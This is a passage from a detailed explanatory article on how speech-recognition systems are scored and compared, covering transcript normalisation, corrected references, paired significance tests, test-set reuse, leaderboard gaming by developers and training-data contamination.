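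Amazon and Microsoft changed places three times as the scoring changed. Amazon led under the original rules. The 2003 mapping file, which scored listeners' noises such as "uh-huh" more leniently, put Microsoft ahead, and the corrected references put Amazon back in front. Making those noises optional then gave Microsoft a lead that it kept. Removing them from the output made no difference to Microsoft's score, so its service probably wrote very few of them. That won't matter to a customer who wants readable minutes, but the earlier ranking, with Amazon ahead, may be a better guide for someone studying how people take turns in conversation.

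Google's service was also designed to leave out such noises and hesitations. NIST's program uses time stamps to assign each output word to a segment of the reference, so a word with a slightly wrong time can land in the wrong segment and count as two errors. Scoring each side of the call as one segment avoids this and lowered Google's error rate from 7.55% to 6.42%, its largest late gain.

The study also scored the human transcripts. Rev, at $1.25 a minute, had an error rate of 4.84%, and TranscribeMe's "verbatim" service, at $2.75 a minute, had 4.33%. Microsoft's automatic service, at about three cents a minute, fell between them at 4.50%. Two cheaper or less detailed human transcripts, which did not say who was speaking, had rates of 11.72% and 12.95%, mostly because of missing words. The scoring may also have raised their rates, since it required merging the two sides of each call into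 one reference, which could have put overlapping speech in the wrong order.

Human transcribers leave out stutters and other words that carry little meaning, so Faria and colleagues propose a second measure called precision, which is the share of words in the output that are correct. All four human services scored between 97.2% and 97.5%, while the best commercial system scored 96.4% on the full recordings. IBM's research system scored 98.1%.

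A reference checked with the help of human transcripts may lean towards human choices in doubtful places. That would favour the human services, so it can't explain IBM's lead of two points over the better one. IBM's system had a less obvious advantage, because it received the calls already cut into utterances at the reference's boundaries, as NIST's rules allowed, while the people got whole conversations. Using the reference's boundaries lowered Google's error rate from 6.42% to 5.09% and Microsoft's from 4.50% to about 4.0%. IBM's lead is larger than either of these gains, though nobody has measured how its system would perform without the boundaries.

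### Normalisers for today's systems

Public leaderboards replace the mapping file with software called a normaliser. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* needs one because its test sets follow different conventions. Some references keep capitals, punctuation and "um", others have none of them, and some models drop hesitations on purpose. Its normaliser closely follows the one OpenAI published with its Whisper recogniser. It strips capitals and punctuation, turns number words such as "zero" into digits, standardises spelling and deletes filler words. Under NIST's rules an "um" added to the denominator, but the normaliser removes it from both transcripts, so it no longer does.

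These rules are mainly for English. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that Whisper's software does only basic clean-up in other languages, and that evaluators often overlook this, including on the Open ASR Leaderboard. In Spanish, a system can be marked wrong for writing "52" where the reference has "cincuenta y dos", so the error rate partly measures how each model writes numbers.

A language model can recognise more of these harmless differences, but it also hides some real mistakes. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual test, had 20,357 outputs that differed from the reference as written. Whisper's rules reconciled 23.2% of them, while a normaliser based on a language model reconciled 49.3%. Among the outputs that people had also rated, however, the language model rewrote 12 of 263 significant errors (4.6%) to match the reference, which removed them from the score. The ranking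 of providers stayed the same when the benchmark's developers judged the raw text, so the mistakes did little damage in this case. Hiding the reference from the language model made the results worse overall, because it could then convert the same number differently in the reference and the output.

Some users care about the formatting that a normaliser removes. *Preference-ASR* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions about format, such as a request to write "22nd". A standard normaliser would convert that to "twenty second" and penalise a model for following the instruction. The test therefore switches off any rule that conflicts with the instruction and keeps the others.

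Normalisation also can't correct for every habit of a collection's transcribers, and a model can learn those habits. *asr_eval* (2026) describes an experiment in which its developers trained a medium-sized Whisper model further on the training data from a collection of Russian voice messages. After 800 training steps, the error rate had improved by around 3% against the original references, whichever normaliser they used, but it hadn't improved at all against new references that listed every acceptable variant. The model had apparently picked up the transcribers' conventions without getting any better at recognising speech. The developers could see this only by listing the variants, which takes much more work than running a normaliser.

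### Correcting the references

Errors in reference transcripts are an old problem on Switchboard. In the late 1990s ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University, revised the transcripts and segment boundaries of 1,000 conversations, and reported that retraining a recogniser on the corrected segments lowered its error rate by 2%. Newer collections contain errors too. In February 2026 Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that produced *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), published corrected references for two widely used test sets, VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (companies' calls with investors). One original reference had "third counties" for "third countries". Another left out the "Thank you" at the start of a speech and had "it is" where the speaker said "it's".

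After the corrections, error rates fell by an average of 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22, which is a lot when the three best systems on the corrected VoxPopuli set score between 1.7% and 1.8%. The effect varied by system, with Rev AI's rate on VoxPopuli falling by 5.4 points and that of Google's Chirp 2 rising by 1.4. The company that made the corrections dropped a third set, of recorded meetings, because its transcripts had so many errors that fixing them would have required too many judgement calls. It also added rules to Whisper's normaliser so that "7:00pm" matches "7pm" and "Mateo" matches "Matteo". Half the weight in its index now goes to a new set of private recordings.

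Which transcript counts as "correct" depends on what the test is for. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) scored dictation systems on the same messages against both the script the speaker meant to dictate and a record of what the speaker said. Gemini Smart, which tidies up repeats and self-corrections, was the only system to do worse against the record than against the script. The difference was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.6, so the true difference could be zero. The record could itself be biased, because the researchers drafted it from places where the verbatim systems agreed. To check, they rebuilt it eleven times, each time leaving out the suggestions that depended on one system. No system's error rate rose by more than 0.3 points without its own suggestions. Anyone who uses machine output to correct a reference transcript could run the same check.

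Scores are also hard to reproduce if nobody records how the text was cleaned. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021), Mansfield, Ng and colleagues tried to repeat Stolcke and Droppo's results from the same human and machine transcripts. On the Switchboard test they expected error rates of 6.1% for the machine and 6.2% for people, but got 6.9% and 7.0%. They could not trace the cause because the earlier paper did not describe its text cleaning in detail. One likely reason is that Mansfield's team counted each contraction as one word, which left 20,200 words in the reference instead of 21,400. With the same number of errors, that alone would raise a rate of 5.9% to about 6.25%. The rates they expected also match Stolcke and Droppo's averages across speakers, while Stolcke and Droppo's rates over all words were 5.8% and 5.9%. Mansfield and colleagues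 published their own cleaning scripts.

### How wide the error bars are

Even with perfect references and agreed rules, a test set is only a sample of speech. Take an error rate of 5.9% on the 21,400 words of the Switchboard test. If each word were an independent trial, like the toss of a biased coin, the standard error would be

√(0.059 × 0.941 / 21,400) ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 points.

A 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, would run from 5.6% to 6.2%.

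But words are not independent. A recogniser that gets one word wrong often gets the next one wrong too, and it does badly throughout a call if the speaker mumbles or the line is poor. Stolcke and Droppo report that their machine's error rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the test's 40 speakers. Treating each speaker as one observation gives a standard error of 2.8 / √40, or about 0.44 points, and an interval from about 5.0% to 6.8%. By this calculation, the 21,400 words carry about as much information as 2,800 independent ones. Recording new speakers would make the estimate more precise than recording the same ones for longer.

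This wider interval suits a claim about how well a system transcribes telephone callers in general, but it is far too wide for deciding which of two systems is better if both transcribed the same calls.

### Why paired tests work better

If one speaker mumbles, both systems suffer, so much of the variation cancels out when the tester subtracts one system's errors from the other's. Stolcke and Droppo's figures show by how much. Across the Switchboard speakers, the error rates of their machine and of human transcribers had standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.4 points and a correlation of 0.65. If the two had transcribed different speakers, 40 each, the standard error of the difference would be √((2.8² + 3.4²) / 40), about 0.70 points. With the same speakers, the formula subtracts the shared variation:

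√((2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) / 40) ≈ 0.42 points.

An unpaired test would need nearly three times as many speakers for the same precision. Two versions of one recogniser are likely to be more alike than a machine and a person. If both versions had a standard deviation of 2.8 and their correlation were 0.95, the standard error would be 0.14 points, and a difference of 0.3 points would be significant at the usual level.

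The standard paired test in speech recognition goes back to Gillick and Cox (1989), *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*. They considered McNemar's test, which uses the items that one system got right and the other got wrong. They found it most suitable for words spoken in isolation, because it assumes errors are independent. For connected speech, they proposed a matched-pairs test that compares whole stretches of words.

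Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* works through an example. The scorer cuts the recording into segments, each bounded by words that both systems got right or by the edge of an utterance. The idea is that a run of errors ends once both systems are back on track, so errors in one segment should tell little about errors in the next. For each segment, the scorer subtracts system B's errors from system A's. In the example, A made 2, 0, 1 and 1 errors in four segments and B made 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the differences are 2, −1, −1 and 1. The test statistic is

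W = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of segments)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so W = 0.25 / (1.5 / √4) = 0.33. With more than about 50 segments, W follows a normal distribution if the systems are equally good, and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Four segments are too few for a real test, but a W of 0.33 would be far from significant even with enough segments. Passages that both systems transcribed perfectly don't enter the calculation as differences, however long they are.

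The assumption about segments suited recognisers whose language models used only the previous two words, but it is shakier for newer systems that use much longer context. It also does not allow for system A being consistently better with one speaker's accent and B with another's. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes an alternative that keeps each speaker's utterances together. The tester draws speakers at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then calculates the difference between the two systems' error rates on this new set, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to which speakers were in the test.

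A paired test can't correct an unfair comparison. If one system writes "I am" and the other writes "I'm", and the scorer accepts only one form, the test will show a highly significant difference that reflects spelling rather than recognition accuracy.

### When first place means little

NIST published statistical comparisons with its March 2000 scores, so readers could check whether AT&T's 29.0% was really better than BBN's 29.1%. Most public leaderboards today rank models only by average score. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that an average score is too little evidence for calling a model "state of the art". Readers take the phrase to mean that a model is clearly better on most tasks and would stay ahead if the tasks changed slightly.

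Oh checked these three assumptions on ten leaderboards, including the October 2025 version of the Open ASR Leaderboard. The top 20 speech models there form 190 pairs, and each model had an error rate on each of eight test sets. A pair failed if the average gap was tiny compared with how much the gap varied between test sets, if the higher-ranked model won on 60% of the sets or fewer (at most four of the eight), or if removing up to a fifth of the sets (one of the eight) could reverse the order. The higher-ranked model won on four sets or fewer in 66 pairs, and removing one set could reverse the order in 61. Altogether, 45.79% of the pairs failed at least one check. The gap between first and second place was 0.11 points.

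Only 17 of the 190 pairs (8.95%) differed significantly on a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. The test has little power here, as Oh acknowledges, because it treats each set as a single observation and there are only eight. To reach significance, a model has to win on at least six sets and lose only where the gap is small. A matched-pairs test on the thousands of underlying recordings could well show that many more of these differences are real for those eight sets. Oh's analysis instead addresses whether a lead is likely to carry over to a ninth kind of speech, and for that the number of sets matters more than the number of words.

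Oh also considers the objection that engineers only need to know which model does best on average. He accepts that the average is useful for choosing a model, but not that it justifies a claim of general superiority. He proposes that authors describe what they measured, in words such as "achieves lowest average error", and report how often the model won and by how much. He doesn't propose requiring them to pass his three checks. The top two models on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 had average error rates of 5.42% and 5.47%. The first had the lowest average error on the leaderboard's recordings under its normaliser, but a buyer with different recordings would have good reason to try both.

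## What happens when a test set is reused

A paired test assumes that nobody used the test data to choose the systems. This is rarely true of a public test set. A laboratory with the recordings and the reference transcripts can score its systems every day and keep whichever does best. After enough rounds, its published error rate will be too low, even if nobody trained on the test set or broke a rule.

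### How the bias builds up

1. A team trains many variants of a recogniser and scores each one on the test set.
2. Each score reflects the variant's true error rate plus some luck, because some variants happen to suit these speakers.
3. The team publishes the variant with the lowest error rate, which is probably lucky as well as good.
4. Other teams copy the published design, try their own variants of it on the same test, and publish the best of those.

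The bias from step 3 is easy to estimate. If k variants are equally good, and luck moves each score independently by a standard deviation of s, the best one looks better than it is by roughly

s × √(2 ln k)

Suppose 100 variants all have a true error rate of 6.0% and s is 0.1 points. (Two versions of a recogniser whose error rates correlate at 0.95 across the 40 Switchboard speakers would each have about this much independent luck.) The square root is 3.03, so the best variant should score about 5.7%. The formula somewhat overstates the improvement, and the exact average for the best score is 5.75%.

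| Variants tried | Bias by the formula (points) | Exact average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The number of variants has little effect on the bias. Trying 10,000 instead of 100 adds only 0.14 points, while doubling s doubles the bias. As in a paired test, only luck that differs between the variants contributes to it.

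Step 4 can do much more damage, because a team that starts from a lucky design keeps that lucky gain and adds its own. Suppose ten teams work in turn, each trying 100 variants of the previous team's best system. If the lucky gains added up fully, the tenth team would report an error rate of 3.5% for a system whose true rate is still 6.0%. Picking the best of 1,000 variants tried side by side would give about 5.7%. In practice, the gains from successive teams don't fully add up, because later changes partly undo or duplicate earlier ones.

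Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each choice adapts to earlier results on the same data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a test set in the strictest sense once information from it has reached the people building the model.

### Two decades on the Switchboard test

NIST made the Switchboard test for a single evaluation in 2000. The Linguistic Data Consortium later distributed the transcripts, so any laboratory could score itself as often as it liked. *Deep Speech* (2014) used the 2000 test to compare its neural network with earlier research. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) called Switchboard the "de facto standard experimental testbed". It suggested that people used Switchboard because it was the largest public collection of real conversation, and because techniques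 that worked on it tended to work elsewhere. The best error rate the paper cited from the 2000 evaluation was Cambridge University's 19.3%, and its own system's was 8.0%.

By 2017 IBM had reached 5.5% and was worried about overfitting. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* therefore added results on NIST's telephone tests from 2002, 2003 and 2004 and on a development set from 2004. Nobody had used these four sets for more than a decade, so IBM was fairly confident that gains on them would be real. In the table, "before" is a single neural network of the previous year's design with a simple language model, and "after" is the full new system.

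| Test set | Speakers | Words | WER before | WER after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 40 | 21,400 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 31% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 40 | 21,600 | 14.3% | 10.3% | 28% |
| NIST 2002 | 120 | 64,000 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 32% |
| NIST 2003 | 144 | 76,000 | 11.6% | 8.3% | 28% |
| NIST 2004 | 72 | 36,700 | 11.0% | 8.0% | 27% |
| Development set, 2004 | 72 | 37,800 | 10.8% | 8.0% | 26% |

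The error rate fell by 26% to 32% on the four little-used sets and by 31% on Switchboard, so nearly all of that year's improvement carried over. This is weak evidence about earlier years, because the "before" system was already the product of long development on Switchboard, and any luck from that development would affect both the before and after error rates. IBM considered an average over all the sets, around 8%, a more realistic measure of its system than 5.5%. But the gap between 5.5% and 8% doesn't measure the amount of overfitting, because the sets contain different calls and some are harder.

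In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021), IBM reported an error rate of 4.3% on the 2000 Switchboard test. Its researchers had used a grid search on that test to choose the settings for how the recogniser searches for the best transcript. They also checked their results on NIST's 2001 and 2003 tests to guard against fitting the 2000 data. They admitted in the paper that they had tuned on the test, that most of its speakers were in the training data, and that earlier work might have overestimated the human error rate. The score was still the best published result a year later, when Faria and colleagues quoted the admission at the start of their own study of the same test.

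### The speakers in the training data

In a 2017 paper, IBM researchers called a different flaw the "biggest problem" with the Switchboard test: 36 of the test's 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They wrote that their models were very good at memorising the speech patterns of speakers in the training data, so the system might do worse with new speakers.

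The overlap arose from how Texas Instruments collected the calls. About 500 people took part and were paid per call, and *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* notes that they could call as often as they liked. Anyone who picks test conversations from such a collection will include speakers who also made other calls, unless they check for this. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that whoever selected the 2000 test overlooked it. IBM learned of the overlap from a report on the 2000 evaluation, so the information had been available for 17 years. In a series with new recordings every year, the next test could have corrected the mistake, but researchers kept using the 2000 test, so the overlap remained.

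Stolcke and Droppo checked whether the overlap had helped Microsoft's recogniser. Its average error rate was 5.9% on the 36 speakers it had seen in training and 7.5% on the four it had not. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% on the first group and 7.7% on the second. The four unseen speakers were apparently just harder to understand, which would explain the recogniser's gap without memorisation.

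That is a good reason not to take the 1.6-point gap as evidence of memorisation. It is much weaker evidence that there was none, because four speakers are too few to tell us much. The machine's error rate was 0.1 points lower than people's on the seen speakers and 0.2 points lower on the unseen ones, so the best estimate is that familiarity gave it no benefit. Based on how much error rates vary across speakers, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true benefit could be as large as about 2.7 points, nearly half the error rate. Stolcke and Droppo conclude that the overlap "seems to have no major effect", but their data don't rule one out.

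Detecting a half-point benefit this way would take more than 200 speakers of each kind. It would be more efficient to remove the test speakers' other calls from the training data, retrain the recogniser, and score it on the same 36 people. The experimenter would also need a control recogniser trained with the same number of other people's calls removed, because having less training data raises the error rate by itself.

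### What replications of image benchmarks found

In image recognition, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied test-set reuse more directly. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions, and then ran a decade's worth of published models on them.

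Every model did worse on the new test sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, and the newest models lost less than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of test results to build on.

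Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. They split the drop in accuracy into three parts: the effect of adapting to the old test, the difference between the old and new images, and sampling error. Sampling error was too small to matter, but they couldn't separate the first two for a single model, so the argument depends on the pattern across models.

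Speech researchers usually measure progress by error rate, and the pattern looks different in those terms. On the new test set, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the oldest model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Harder images could also cause this, so it doesn't show adaptive overfitting. Still, the stable ranking of the models is better evidence against overfitting than the size of the drops.

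Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allows a comparison without this complication. It splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. Because the split is random, any systematic gap between the two scores should come from adapting to the public part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign of such adaptation. Among the highest-scoring submissions, the effects were typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

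The exceptions were competitions with large gaps. Some had tiny test sets, in one case 209 public and 209 private examples. Another used brain recordings from seven people, and its organisers had divided the data by person instead of at random. The Switchboard test somewhat resembles these exceptions because it has only 40 speakers. An effect of just under one point would also be large on a test where the best error rate is 4.3% and new records often differ by a few tenths of a point.

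### Why the effect is usually small

The most convincing explanation is that competing models make mostly the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that, because of this similarity, chance inflates the best model's score much less than the number of models suggests, which means s in the formula is small. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. A speech recogniser chooses among tens of thousands of words, so speech tests should also be harder to overfit.

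In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, because both methods picked the same combination in 48% of runs. On MRPC, a much smaller test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 0.99 to 1.58 points. When they tried the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the images Recht's team had collected, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

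These gains amount to about 2% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 7% to 9% on MRPC. If IBM's tuning in 2021 helped by similar proportions, it made the 4.3% error rate between 0.1 and 0.4 points lower than it would have been otherwise. This is only a rough guess, since the tasks are so different.

Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should be free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. This is reasonable where everyone does it, but unfair where only some do. In their CIFAR-10 results, a model called VGG reached 93.58% accuracy when tuned without the test set, just behind a rival with 93.61%. Tuning on the test set raised VGG to 93.71%, enough to overtake the rival if only VGG were tuned that way. They also measured only one search at a time, so their experiment did not cover how the effect builds up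 across many laboratories, which is the main worry with a 20-year-old test.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable protection is fresh data in every round, as in the DARPA tests. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into development data after its round, so the old recordings remain useful. However, new recordings cost money, and scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. IBM's 2017 system scored from 5.5% to 10.3% on six telephone tests, so a change of that size between two annual tests could come entirely from the choice of calls.

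An organiser can restore comparability with a fixed test set that stays sealed for years and is used only to measure change. The easiest time to make one is at the start, by dividing the test data at random and keeping half secret. Recht and colleagues knew of no such secret half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to rebuild the collections and then argue about whether the new images were harder. However, halving the number of speakers widens the error bars on each half by about 40%, and the organiser has to run the systems itself or trust the developers with the recordings. A fixed set also becomes dated. Recht and colleagues took care to use photographs from the original period because cars and mobile phones had changed so much since.

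Limiting submissions is cheaper than collecting new test data. Kaggle restricts how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that such limits improve reliability much, because they found little overfitting. But limits still matter if one entrant can make many attempts and hide the bad ones, which new test data don't prevent.

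Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers had let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment is simple and the gap is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. The researchers recommend a public limit on how many variants a company can test at once, for example three, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The ban would give companies less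 privacy during development, which the researchers accept is a legitimate reason for testing anonymously.

The remaining remedies restrict what a score reveals, which can matter if someone deliberately attacks the test. Someone could submit 1,000 random answer sheets to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every sheet that scores below half, and then take a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet would get about 60% right on this test but only about 50% on any other. The best single random sheet would get about 51.6%, so most of the gain comes from combining information from many scores.

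In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that resists overfitting through repeated submissions. It releases a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the submission beats the previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so most random submissions reveal nothing. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas under Kaggle's method it can grow with the square root of that number. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same leaderboard because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

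A margin also hides small but real improvements. In 2017, IBM trained its network to ignore differences between speakers, which lowered the error rate by 0.1 or 0.2 points on all six test sets. With a margin of 0.3 points, the leaderboard would not have shown this improvement, and speech recognition has advanced largely through steps of this size. The method is also weaker against people with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the method needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

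Other methods add random noise to every score, so that developers can't tell a lucky gain from the noise. In the worst case, this allows quadratically more queries than exact scores do, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. But it also makes each score less precise for honest developers.

These guarantees are weaker for tests that report many scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) considered leaderboards that let users weigh several criteria as they like, so many different models can count as the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows like that logarithm, the test data needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies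 the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, using random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker finished first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

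Applying margins or noise to reported scores protects a reused test set only while the organiser alone has the answers. The Switchboard test's transcripts are published, so anyone who has them can compute an exact score as many times as they like.

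## When models learn the public tests

Repeatedly choosing the system with the best test score gradually fits it to the test indirectly. A model can also learn a public test directly if its training data include the test's sentences or recordings, which is called contamination. Even if the model never saw a test sentence, its score can improve because developers chose training data for their similarity to the test, or because it learned the spelling habits and mistakes of the test's transcribers. Both count as benchmark-specific optimisation when the gains don't carry over to other speech.

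### Test sentences in the training text

Many newer speech recognisers combine a large language model with a component that processes sound. Developers train the language model on huge collections of public text, which include the sources of some speech tests. LibriSpeech uses recordings of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and volunteers for Common Voice, another widely used speech collection, read many sentences from Wikipedia. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched for these books and sentences in the Pile, a text collection commonly used to train language models. The Pile contained the source books for 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. Its Wikipedia articles contained exact matches for 10,388 of Common Voice's 32,796 English development and test sentences (32%).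 The true share for Common Voice could be higher, because the search missed sentences with slightly different wording.

Checking whether a finished model gives leaked sentences a higher probability than the rest can't show whether it benefited from the leak, because the leaked sentences may be easier to predict anyway. Tseng and colleagues made this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, and found that the leaked sentences were slightly more probable. But they were also more probable under simple statistical models trained on text that contained neither group, so they were easier to predict to begin with. A gap inside one finished model can therefore come from memorisation, easier sentences or both. The comparison of seen and unseen speakers on Switchboard had the same flaw.

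The researchers therefore trained their own models with and without the leak, comparing models of the same design trained on the same amount of text, between 15 and 60 billion tokens (word fragments). For the contaminated versions, they mixed in 82 books that contain LibriSpeech evaluation sentences and weren't already in the Pile. The leaked sentences became more probable in every comparison. In one, perplexity on them fell from 126.3 to 123.8. The effect was largest for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and adding more ordinary text did not weaken it. When a smaller model was trained on each book twice, perplexity fell by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by 0.8 on the others. As a control, the researchers mixed in 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set instead. Perplexity on the leaked sentences then fell by only 0.6, so the addition of books in itself explained little of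 the effect.

They then built speech recognisers from the 6.9-billion-parameter models. They joined each model to a speech encoder, kept both fixed, and trained a small connecting network on LibriSpeech's training recordings. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| LibriSpeech set | Leaked sentences, model without the books | Leaked sentences, model with the books | Other sentences, model without the books | Other sentences, model with the books |
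|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59 | 3.77 | 3.28 | 2.77 |
| Development, other | 6.51 | 5.93 | 7.39 | 7.01 |
| Test, clean | 3.94 | 3.50 | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Test, other | 6.85 | 6.97 | 6.88 | 6.89 |

Averaged over the four test sets, the error rate fell by 0.18 points on the leaked sentences and by 0.31 points on sentences that neither model had seen, so there is no sign that the leak itself reduced errors. On the clean test set, the error rate on leaked sentences fell from 3.94% to 3.50%, but it fell nearly as much on the unseen sentences. The contaminated recognisers did assign higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, but Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shift was too small to change which candidate transcript ranked first.

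This is reassuring only for models of this size and for text that leaked into their training data once or twice. Larger models memorise more, and outsiders often can't tell what a commercial model was trained on. *PazaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, therefore advises readers to treat its results as comparisons between models rather than absolute estimates. Even these comparisons are reliable only if the models had similar exposure to the test.

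Testing on new text is a better control. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to correct a recogniser's transcripts of West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9% on Common Voice, whose sentences are public. The researchers then recorded 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the study. The rate on these sentences fell from 21.1% to 13.8%. The relative improvement was about a third on both sets, so GPT-5.1 was correcting errors rather than remembering sentences. Only four people, all men, read the new sentences, but that matters little when the question is whether the model had memorised the text.

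Contamination has a much larger effect when the training data include the test recordings and their transcripts. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) deliberately trained Whisper on a Swiss German test set, which cut its error rate on that set from about 28.6% to 13.88%. In a preliminary trial, Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 3.9%. Akeret argues that contamination also inflated two published results of 17.1% and 17.5%. There is some evidence for this in the case of the 17.5% system, whose description listed the test set alongside the training data without separating them. The 17.1% system was evaluated on a different test, so Akeret's experiment provides little evidence about it.

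### Training data that resemble the test

A developer can remove every test sentence from the training data and still fit a model to the test. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) describes doing this with a Turkish recogniser. Gündüz, of Istanbul Technical University, trained Whisper's "turbo" version further on 997 hours of Turkish podcasts, broadcasts, lectures and read sentences, chosen to match the public tests on a community leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainer scored the new model, which ranked first on two of the public tests and on the overall average, but did worse than the original turbo model on a private test of noisy recordings.

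| Test | Gündüz's model | Whisper turbo, its starting point | Whisper large-v3, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech (public) | 9.02% | 12.17% | 11.93% |
| Common Voice (public) | 8.73% | not listed | 9.53% |
| Private noisy recordings | 12.82% | 11.87% | 11.35% |
| FLEURS sentences, 20 sound conditions | 13.49% | 10.92% | not in this test |

The last row comes from a test by a software certification centre at the same university. The centre supplied Gündüz's computers but did not help choose the models, and Gündüz did not help design the test. The centre took 100 read sentences from FLEURS, a public collection, and tested the models on each one, both clean and with various kinds of noise and compression. The extra training raised the error rate by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.2, even though the training data included eight hours of FLEURS speech.

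Gündüz had tried to guard against this with small in-house test sets. On one of them, a set of 120 clips that stood in for the private test, a later version of the model scored 7.52%, better than large-v3 at 7.79% and turbo at 8.00%. On the certification centre's test, that version was 1.3 points worse than turbo. The in-house clips came from the same pool of broadcasts as some of the training data, so they couldn't reveal what the pool lacked. A larger sample had the same problem. On 4,181 clips held out from another training source, a rebuilt model beat large-v3 by 3.2 points, but on the full FLEURS test it was slightly worse, at 8.34% against 8.26%. Gündüz concludes that developers should choose between models with at least one test from an independent source. They should also test the unmodified starting model, because a ranking of fine-tuned models alone can't show that the extra training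 did harm.

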